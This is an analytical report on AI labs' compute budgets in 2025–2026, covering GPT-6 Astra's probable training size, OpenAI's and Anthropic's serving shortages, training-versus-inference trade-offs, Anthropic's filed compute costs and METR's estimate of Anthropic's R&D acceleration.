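Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6's training run would be far larger than GPT-5's and probably larger than GPT-4.5's. It reasoned that RL would soon be too large a part of each run to grow tenfold without greatly increasing the total compute, and that OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. It said a shortage of good pretraining data or RL tasks could prevent this growth. Kaiser also expected OpenAI to return to very large pretraining runs in 2026 and to distil the results.

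OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't give the training compute. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped" and as the first from Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. A looped model passes each token through some of the same layers more than once, so it uses more operations per token than an unlooped model with the same number of parameters.

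GPT-6 Astra's higher price is weak evidence that it is a bigger model than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But Astra used only a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so OpenAI could raise the price per token without making that work more expensive for customers. Astra also scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 162 for Sol, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but that gain could have come from pretraining, RL or both.

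The loss curve is more informative. Loss began to improve with GPT-5.3, reached GPT-4.5's level with GPT-5.5, and was far lower for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, it would fall by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell in the previous four years. A fall of 0.12 means the model assigns, on average, about 13% more probability to the correct next token.

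Either more compute or a better recipe would produce such a fall. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers loss by 0.1. A fall of 0.1 could then come from ten times the compute with the old recipe, from the same compute with a recipe ten times as efficient, or from a little over a threefold increase in both compute and efficiency. A larger share of code in the training data could also help on this test. Raschka would like to see the chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

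gw thinks both causes contributed. Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. That is close to where the curve bends. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements all at once, and then used its much larger fleet for one or more bigger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for a run of three to four months. gw offers this as the explanation that others should have to disprove, without claiming to know that it is true.

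The bend in the loss curve does not appear in broader measures of capability, including Epoch AI's index. METR hypothesized in December that this is because models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured a related gap in open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base had the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models are similar, a great deal of their progress comes from work that pretraining loss doesn't measure, including RL that may use as much compute as pretraining.

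Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 and GPT-4.5 was therefore probably right. It would be wrong only if better recipes accounted for the entire fall in loss since GPT-4.5 and OpenAI did little additional RL, despite having several times as many chips. But the forecast could be right even if training compute did not return to its old growth rate of fivefold a year. GPT-6 Astra came out about eighteen months after GPT-4.5, so at that rate its training run would have used about 2.2 x 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be less than half that size, but still five times the size of GPT-4.5's.

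## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026: serving users when capacity is short

In 2025 and 2026, serving customers often competed with larger training runs for chips, and both OpenAI and Anthropic ran short. By their own accounts, OpenAI took compute from research in at least one shortage, while Anthropic reserved a minimum amount of compute for model development and rationed customers' usage.

### OpenAI in 2025

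In late March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and announced temporary limits on image requests, as Fortune (2025) reported. The following Monday, ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour. Altman warned that releases would be late and service sometimes slow, according to eDiscovery Today's *Capacity Issues* (2025).

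In May Altman said that OpenAI had done "a lot of unnatural things" to find extra chips, including borrowing compute from research, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a video that December that the company had moved "a bunch of compute from research" to deployment, which was "really sacrificing the future for the present", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Both men were arguing for more data centres, so they had a reason to stress the damage, but they agree that compute moved from research to serving users.

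Neither said how many chips moved or for how long. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily over 2025, it had about 560,000 H100-equivalents at the end of March. A tenth of that would be 56,000, nearly as many as the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster. Moving even that share could have delayed a flagship-sized run, though there is no evidence that this transfer did.

GPT-5's launch in August caused another shortage. Traffic to OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, doubled within 48 hours and reached capacity, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Altman then published an order of priorities, which The Stack reproduced. Paying ChatGPT users came first and would get more usage than before GPT-5. API customers came second, up to the capacity already set aside for them, which left room for about 30% growth. Improvements to the free version of ChatGPT came third,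 and any further API demand came last. Altman expected OpenAI's compute fleet to roughly double in five months.

The four priorities do not include research, so they don't show whether OpenAI protected research or took chips from it again.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. The company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but in the first quarter it grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold, according to Search Engine Journal. Those rates are equivalent to 1.8-fold and threefold growth in a quarter, so if revenue is a fair measure of demand, Anthropic ended the quarter with about 1.7 times the demand it had planned for.

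Anthropic responded to the shortage by tightening its existing limits on how much each subscriber could use Claude in any five hours during peak times. Its core services were available about 99.1% of the time, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its growth had hurt reliability and performance, especially at peak hours.

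Users also complained that Claude's work had got worse. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company does not degrade its models to cope with demand. But Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts at least three times when botched attempts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, less capable. Both accounts can be true, because the spokesperson was denying that Anthropic degrades its models on purpose.

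In May, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company was holding daily meetings to allocate compute between model development, internal use and customers (Invest Like the Best, *Krishna Rao*, 2026; transcript in Sozai, *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*). He said Anthropic "will not go below" a certain level of compute for model development, even if this made customers harder to serve and forced the company to do "unnatural things". Altman had earlier used the phrase "unnatural things" for taking compute away from research.

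In May Anthropic eased its shortage by renting all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits the day it announced the deal, and removed the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers. Anthropic attributed the higher limits to this and other compute deals, and did not mention taking compute from research.

Rao did not say how high the minimum for model development was, so Anthropic may have moved a good deal of compute from research to customers before reaching it. Nothing in its statements suggests that it moved compute from customers to research.

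### Which chips can move

How quickly a lab can react to a shortage depends on its internal budgets. OpenAI reassessed its teams' compute budgets every quarter, according to Fortune (2024). Rao said Anthropic could adjust its allocation on a relatively short time horizon. A team may not receive the compute it was promised. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20% of the compute the company had secured by 2023, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received it.

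Large training runs are hard to shrink temporarily. The chips exchange results after every batch, so they need a fast network and must all run at the same pace. To free a tenth of them, engineers would normally have to stop the run, save the model and restart on a smaller cluster. Serving is more flexible because a lab can run many separate copies of a model in different places. A lab can therefore serve customers from a training cluster more easily than it can train a flagship model on chips scattered across serving sites.

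The type of chip also matters, because processing a prompt mostly requires fast arithmetic, while generating an answer mostly requires fast memory. Anthropic uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips for both development and serving. Rao said this took years of work, including building its own compilers (programs that translate a model's code into instructions for a chip), and that the company still matches each generation of chips to the work it does best. Reinforcement learning makes this matching easier because it is, in Rao's words, "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function", so chips that are good at serving are also good at most of this training.

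Demand also varies during the day. Suppose a lab needs 100,000 chips for customers during the busiest twelve hours and 40,000 during the other twelve. If it reserves 100,000 around the clock, customers leave 30% of the chip-hours unused. RL attempts, synthetic data generation and small experiments can use those hours because they can stop and resume. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours.

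Amazon and Google use some chips to serve Claude through their own clouds, and Anthropic may be unable to redirect those chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that this serving used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It based the estimate on the $360 million that Anthropic shared with its cloud partners that year, which suggests that they sold around $1 billion of access to Claude.

### What a larger model costs to serve

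A larger model needs more arithmetic for each token, and the chips take longer to read it from memory, which is often slower than the arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example using Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The model takes up 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits per parameter. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read all of it, and must do so for every step of generation. One reading can produce a token for each of several hundred users, so serving them together divides the reading time among them. The rack must also read each user's stored context separately.

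In this idealised calculation, adding users makes the rack more efficient until there are about 870 of them, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With prompts of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, that happens at only 130 users. A model twice the size takes the chips twice as long to read and leaves less memory for users' contexts. According to The Information, Anthropic described Claude Mythos as "a large, compute-intensive model" and "very expensive" in a draft it published by accident.

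Chips generate far fewer tokens a second when prompts are longer. After adjusting the calculation to match real tests, Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second for a model like Kimi with 8,000-token prompts. The estimate falls to 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, which are common when agents work on large programs.

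Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. If both trends continued, the compute used per token would have to fall by about two-thirds every year for labs to meet demand without giving serving a larger share of their chips. Otherwise, they would have to raise prices, ration use or take chips from development.

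The demand figure is much less reliable than the supply figure. It relies partly on the tokens processed by Google and other providers, and these totals mix small models with large ones. Falling prices have also contributed to the growth in token use. At the end of 2025, total capacity was still enough to process all the world's tokens at short and medium prompt lengths. Epoch AI expects the shortage mainly in large models working with long contexts, which is the business Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for.

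### The trade-off between training and inference

A lab can improve a model's answers by training it more, or by using more compute each time it answers. A simple formula for this is

*quality = T^a × i^b*

T is training compute, i is compute per token served, and a and b measure how much T and i contribute. A lab that serves N tokens uses T + N × i compute in total.

Suppose the lab increases T by 1%. It can then reduce i by about a/b percent without making the answers worse. The extra training costs 1% of T, and the saving is a/b percent of N × i. As long as the saving is larger, the lab should train more. When the two are equal, no further change helps:

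*T = (a/b) × N × i, so T / (N × i) = a / b*

Calculus gives the same answer. At constant quality, i is proportional to T^(−a/b), so the derivative of total compute with respect to T is 1 − (a/b) × N × i / T, which is zero at the same point. If a and b are equal, the lab should use as much compute for training as for serving.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses this argument to explain an apparent coincidence, that training a model took about as much compute as a year of serving OpenAI's users. Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so a training run took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

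Epoch AI starts from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that labs can often cut the compute for either training or inference about tenfold by using a little more than ten times as much for the other. For example, a lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could raise training to 10 units and cut inference to 10, reducing its total from 101 to 20 with equally good answers.

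The result does not require an exactly even trade between training and inference compute. If ten times the training compute saves a hundredfold on inference, the best division is two-thirds training and one-third inference. The two shares would differ tenfold only if a and b did, and the review found no difference that large. Training a smaller model on more data can cut inference compute up to fivefold for about 16 times the training compute. If labs could make that trade at a constant rate, they should put 37% of their compute into training. For sampling many answers and keeping the best, the training share is 67% when checking answers takes little compute.

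Epoch AI thinks the argument is most likely to fail if labs exhaust these methods. A lab that had already made its model as cheap to serve as possible could still spend most of its compute budget on serving. Labs also have to choose T before they know N, and their forecasts can be very wrong, as Anthropic's first quarter of 2026 showed.

### Parity and reported spending

T in the formula is the compute that trains the model being served, and most R&D compute goes elsewhere, so it is fairer to compare serving with final training runs than with all R&D. OpenAI's nearly even split between R&D compute and inference in 2025 is therefore weaker confirmation of the formula than it looks. The last column below applies the published final-run shares to each R&D bill.

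| Company and period | R&D compute ÷ serving | Final runs ÷ serving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1.0 | Unknown |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 20 | 2.5 |

The ratios in the last column are all between 0.25 and 4, so they fit Epoch AI's prediction that neither cost should be ten times the other. This is a lenient test, since any ratio from 0.1 to 10 would have passed. Z.ai's ratio would be lower if its customers ran fewer of its models on their own chips. OpenAI's even split in 2025 may just be a coincidence, since the argument does not determine how much a lab should spend on experiments.

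According to the formula, if a and b are equal, a lab that expects to serve ten times as many tokens at the same quality should increase both its training compute and its total serving compute by a factor of 3.2. Growth in serving alone is therefore no reason to let compute for flagship training runs grow more slowly than serving compute.

Frequent releases are a better reason. A lab that replaces its model every two months serves far fewer tokens with each one than a lab that keeps its model for a year. Over the year, the lab with frequent releases might use as much compute for training as for serving, but divide the training among six models. Reasoning methods could also have changed the split by making extra compute per answer more useful, which raises b relative to a.

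### Why heavy use favours smaller models

Serving a heavily used model soon takes as much compute in total as training it did. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and serving takes two, so the totals are equal once a lab has served three times as many tokens as it trained the model on, whatever the model's size. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 30 trillion, which OpenAI would have needed 300 days to serve at the rate Altman gave, 100 billion a day. By 2026 Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, or about 100 trillion a day, though many of those went through small models.

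These are equal numbers of operations, but they take different amounts of chip time because utilisation differs between training and serving. If utilisation is 40% in training and 10% in serving, serving has used as many chip-hours as training once the lab has served three-quarters as many tokens as it trained on.

Heavy use therefore makes it worthwhile to train a smaller model for longer. In the invented example below, a model with 200 billion active parameters needs 22 trillion training tokens to match one with 400 billion active parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens.

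| Total compute, FLOP | 400 billion parameters | 200 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 1.9 x 10^25 | 2.6 x 10^25 |
| After serving 10 trillion tokens | 2.7 x 10^25 | 3.0 x 10^25 |
| After serving 100 trillion tokens | 9.9 x 10^25 | 6.6 x 10^25 |

The smaller model uses less compute overall once the lab has served 18 trillion tokens. After 100 trillion, it has saved a third of the compute. The lab cannot keep shrinking the model indefinitely, because each further halving of its size needs a larger multiple of the training data.

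The smaller model took 38% more training compute. Serving costs can therefore explain why a lab makes a model small, but they don't explain well why it would use little compute to train it, unless the lab lacks the data or the time to train the small model for longer. OpenAI was short of time when it made GPT-5.

### Whether serving starves research or pays for it

When compute is short, researchers cannot use the chips that are serving customers. In Big Technology's 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the pain of deciding how to allocate compute inside OpenAI "goes up, not down, over time". Spending more cannot end a shortage quickly because, as Rao pointed out, nobody can buy a gigawatt of compute and have it delivered the following week. If a competitor trains a better model during the wait, later revenue may not make up for the delay.

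Customers also help pay for research. Altman told Axios in August 2025 that OpenAI was profitable on inference and would be "a very profitable company" if it did not pay for training. Outside estimates put OpenAI's revenue that year about $4.3 billion above its inference costs, enough to cover a little under half of its R&D compute, with investors covering the rest.

According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its entire compute and infrastructure bill in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third, when short-term capacity raised its costs. Less than a third of the bill for the first half of the year went to serving customers, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in roughly six dollars of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so investors' money can have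 paid for only a small part of its research so far.

High revenue per chip gives labs a reason to use more chips for customers. Rao said Anthropic could earn billions of dollars from the compute its own employees use, but keeps it for them because it speeds up model development. He also thinks customers pay mainly for the best models. If so, a lab that gave research too little compute would soon lose revenue.

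OpenAI's spending suggests that serving users slowed the growth of research but didn't stop it. R&D compute spending nearly doubled in 2025, even though OpenAI had borrowed chips from research for the image launch. If R&D had kept its 2024 share of total compute spending, it would have received about $13 billion instead of $9 billion. The shift to serving left R&D with around 30% less, which is far too small a reduction to explain why GPT-5's training run was no larger than GPT-4.5's.

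A lab could avoid these choices by buying enough compute for the highest demand it might face, but it would pay for the chips even if the customers never came. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while, according to Axios. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

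## Anthropic in 2026: a growing compute bill and most models below 10^26 FLOP

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to list its shares on Nasdaq, in a filing that gave official figures for its compute spending. Six weeks later, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that most of the models the company had released that year took less compute to train than outsiders had assumed. Together, the disclosures show that a typical final training run accounted for only a small part of Anthropic's compute spending.

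### The half-year bill

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the six months to June 30, 2026, and its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the expense was for R&D. Anthropic estimates that less than a third was for serving customers.

An expense is the cost of what a company used in a period, regardless of when it paid, so the figure excludes Anthropic's commitments to future capacity. Unlike the R&D line in OpenAI's audited accounts, it also excludes salaries, which makes it a better measure of compute. Dividing it between serving customers and R&D requires a further estimate, because the same chips can do both.

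| First half of 2026 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.945 billion | Reported expense |
| Serving customers | Under $2.98 billion | Anthropic's estimate of the share |
| R&D, as "most" of the bill | Over $4.47 billion | Reported description |
| R&D, as everything except serving | Over $5.96 billion | Inferred by subtraction |
| Final training runs | Unknown | |

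The subtraction may overstate R&D, because the remainder also includes Anthropic staff's use of Claude for work that is neither serving nor R&D, such as a lawyer asking it to summarise a contract.

Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, more than for the whole first half. Chip-hours grew by less than spending because the company used expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees, enough for about a year and a half of compute at the third quarter's rate.

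### R&D grew faster than serving

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute split from reporting by The Information. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training. It had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so the direct cost of its products was 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI counted as inference. The figures came from projections that Anthropic made near the end of the year and labelled "optimistic". Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

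| | Average half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $2.05 billion | Over $5.96 billion | At least 2.9x |
| Serving | $1.35 billion | Under $2.98 billion | At most 2.2x |
| Revenue | $2.25 billion | $16.3 billion | 7.2x |
| R&D share of compute | 60% | Over 67% | |

For 2026, the table counts everything except serving as R&D. By that measure, R&D's share of the bill rose while Anthropic was rationing its customers, which fits the minimum for model development that Rao described. OpenAI's R&D share, by contrast, fell from nearly three-quarters to about half in 2025.

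Serving cost 60 cents for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and less than 19 cents in the first half of 2026. Such a steep fall suggests that the two figures cover different costs. The 2025 figure may include payment fees, customer support or free users that the 2026 estimate leaves out. But serving must have become much cheaper relative to revenue, because at 60 cents it would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the entire compute bill. Serving customers used a minority of Anthropic's compute, and probably a shrinking one, so it can't have been the main reason that the company's training runs stayed small.

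### One week in July

Anthropic reported in its post on measuring the pace of AI development that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, and AI-driven research used about 12%.

The second category depends on where AI assistance ends and AI-driven research begins. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes how Anthropic distinguishes the two in the same post. AI "collaborates" when it helps people with their research, and "leads" when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research. The 12% presumably covers work closer to the AI-led kind. An engineer who had Claude write all the code for an ablation would then be doing human-led research.

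If no work falls into both categories, 82% of the R&D compute went to something else. The two percentages don't show how much of that was final training runs, human-led experiments, synthetic data or failed attempts, or how many chip-hours were used. As a rough estimate, if R&D took two-thirds of the compute bill, Anthropic's weekly R&D compute cost about $230 million on average in the first half of the year and $510 million in the third quarter. At those rates, safety work cost $14 million to $30 million that week and AI-driven research cost $28 million to $61 million.

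One week is a short sample, and a large training run under way at the time would have lowered both percentages. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

### Most models took less than 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, Kaplan published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since Claude 1 (2023), in response to the curve Pachocki had published for OpenAI two weeks earlier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote in the same post that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many had taken considerably less.

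McCandlish then clarified that the count includes post-training, as backslashN reports. This makes the statement much stronger, because otherwise a model could have used 8 x 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and several times as much for reinforcement learning.

The largest models may be above 10^26 FLOP, since the statement covers only "most" of them. Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, and perhaps Claude Opus 5.5 too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took less. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos costs about five times more than its predecessor, which is some evidence that it is about five times larger. A model with five times the parameters takes five times the compute to train on the same data, so if the predecessor took 7 x 10^25 FLOP, Mythos would have taken 3.5 x 10^26, or more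 if Anthropic also enlarged the dataset. But Anthropic may simply have charged more for a better model.

Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one. The usual formula then gives

*6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 x 10^26 FLOP.*

After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 x 10^25 FLOP. If the new guess is right, a careful outside estimate was about four times too high. Estimates for other closed models could be wrong by as much.

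The number of models Anthropic released also differs from the number of pretraining runs it made. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. They may well share a base model. Suppose a lab pretrains a base model with 6 x 10^25 FLOP and makes three models from it, each with another 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Each model took 7 x 10^25 FLOP in total, and those totals add up to 2.1 x 10^26. The lab used only 9 x 10^25, because the sum counts the base model three times.

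The statement doesn't cover Anthropic's unreleased models. The internal model from November 2026 has a much lower pretraining loss than the released ones, according to 机器之心. As with OpenAI's curve, the cause could be more compute or a better recipe.

### A 10^26 run next to the bill

At 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic and $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million, or 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026.

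That example assumes H100 prices and speeds, although Anthropic also trains on Google and Amazon chips, which may be cheaper for the same work. It applies one utilisation rate to the whole run, although reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. It also assumes that all the spending falls within the half-year. The table changes some of these assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost of the run | Share of the half-year bill |
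|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, as above | $190 million | 2% |
| All in 8-bit arithmetic | $90 million | 1% |
| Half the operations are RL at 10% utilisation | $370 million | 4% |
| $4 per chip-hour | $370 million | 4% |
| Half RL at 10% utilisation, and $4 per chip-hour | $750 million | 8% |
| 3 x 10^26 FLOP, Nesov's guess for Fable 5 | $560 million | 6% |

Even with expensive chips and a lot of inefficient reinforcement learning, a single run of this size stays below a tenth of the bill.

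Anthropic's final-run share depends on the combined cost of all its final runs. If the half-year's spending included five runs at the full 10^26 FLOP and one at 3 x 10^26, they would cost $1.5 billion at the first row's prices, about a quarter of the R&D bill. If the five smaller runs averaged 5 x 10^25 FLOP instead, the share would be 17%. Both shares are higher than the tenth estimated for OpenAI in 2024 and close to MiniMax's 22.6%, but the number of runs is invented, so they only show that a final-run share well below half is plausible for Anthropic too.

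Anthropic could have made a much larger training run than it typically did. At $2 per H100-hour, $8.945 billion buys 4.5 billion chip-hours, or about a million H100s running for six months. Using 30% of those chips for 90 days would give about 7 x 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest run known to Epoch AI. Such a run would be harder in practice, because Anthropic's fleet mixes three makes of chip at many sites. But 10^26 FLOP is only a seventh of that size, so Anthropic could have fallen well short of the estimate and still far exceeded its typical run.

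### Why a lab might train several mid-sized models

A long training run commits a lab to the recipe it had at the start. If recipes improve quickly, the lab can do better by making several shorter runs and updating the recipe each time.

Suppose a lab's chip fleet and the efficiency of its training recipe both grow fourfold over a year. With the better recipe, one operation in December achieves as much as four did in January. The lab can use the year's training compute for one run, adding chips as they arrive, or it can start a new run every three months. In the table below, effective compute is the compute a run uses multiplied by the recipe's efficiency when the run began.

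| Run | Compute used | Efficiency at the start | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to December | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| January to March | 14 | 1.0 | 14 |
| April to June | 20 | 1.4 | 28 |
| July to September | 28 | 2.0 | 55 |
| October to December | 39 | 2.8 | 110 |

The last short run uses 39% as much compute as the year-long run and still produces a slightly better model. The lab has also had three other models to sell in the meantime, and has learned from each what customers use it for and where it fails. If the recipe had not improved, the year-long run would have produced a far better model.

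These growth rates are assumptions, but large improvements happen. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 helped about as much as tripling compute. If Fable 5 took 3 x 10^26 FLOP with the older methods, Anthropic could train an equally strong model with 10^26 FLOP using the new ones. A lab that had just begun a very large run with the older methods would have wasted much of its advantage.

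Reinforcement learning lets a lab improve a model without repeating pretraining, which makes frequent releases easier. The three Sonnet models gained ten points on Epoch AI's index this way. GPT-4.5 gained about as much over GPT-4o with roughly nine times the compute.

Smaller models also take less compute to serve, though this was probably a weaker reason for Anthropic to train them. Serving took less than a third of its compute bill, so a model that needed half the compute per token would free less than a sixth of the total. The saving would matter more at peak hours, when Anthropic was turning customers away.

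However, a lab that stopped enlarging its training runs would miss out on methods that, like the Transformer, become more valuable with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured improvement in efficiency could come from scaling up a handful of such methods, and that better data may account for most software progress.

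If most of the progress comes from data, the case for short runs is weaker than the table implies. A lab can often add better data in the later stages of a run, whereas a new architecture usually means starting again. The growth rate in the table is very uncertain, since Epoch AI finds that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change estimates of algorithmic progress by almost a factor of ten. If efficiency only doubled in a year, the last short run would have 66 units of effective compute, clearly less than the year-long run.

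Anthropic appears to have trained a few large models alongside many smaller ones, and a large model can generate training data for the smaller ones. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos. If so, Opus 4.8 benefited from a larger training run that its own FLOP count might not include.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining run for its next large model until January 2027, which Amodei lists among the company's voluntary steps to slow the frontier. If the run takes the 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP that Nesov expects, it would cost $2.8 billion at $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, or 28% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic can evidently afford such a run, so the lack of a new record in 2026 is due to the delay as well as to how the company divided its compute.

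### What made Anthropic's progress faster

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but also thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. These views are compatible because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. A lab can train its released models with little compute and still need an enormous number of chips for the research that makes this possible.

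From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied a related question at Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, training compute and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

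METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

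Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace, could explain the results for public models alone, but that the results for unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Most of the measurements are of tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

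*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Its conclusion about training compute agrees with Kaplan's disclosure, since most of the models that improved so quickly did not come from very large runs.

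But training compute is not the same as R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

*software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45*

Labour here includes work done by AI. If labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Labour alone would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% puts AI's share of the acceleration at 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

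The filing makes this argument more plausible. Anthropic spent about three times as much on R&D compute in the first half of 2026 as in an average half of 2025. In Tadepalli's formula, tripling R&D compute multiplies the pace of progress by 1.6 even if labour doesn't change, which is a large part of METR's 1.9.

However, that calculation overstates compute's contribution. Before October 2025, Anthropic's spending was also growing several-fold each year, but the pace of progress had not doubled. New ideas get harder to find, so a lab may need rapidly growing R&D compute just to keep improving at the same rate. Compute explains an acceleration only if it began to grow faster, or if AI helped researchers get more out of each experiment. Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute growth, because the price of a chip-hour changed over the period.

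METR had access to figures that bear directly on the question, including training compute for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure of less than half are therefore both judgments about how research works, and Anthropic's published accounts aren't enough to show which is right.

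## xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: labs whose fleets are used differently

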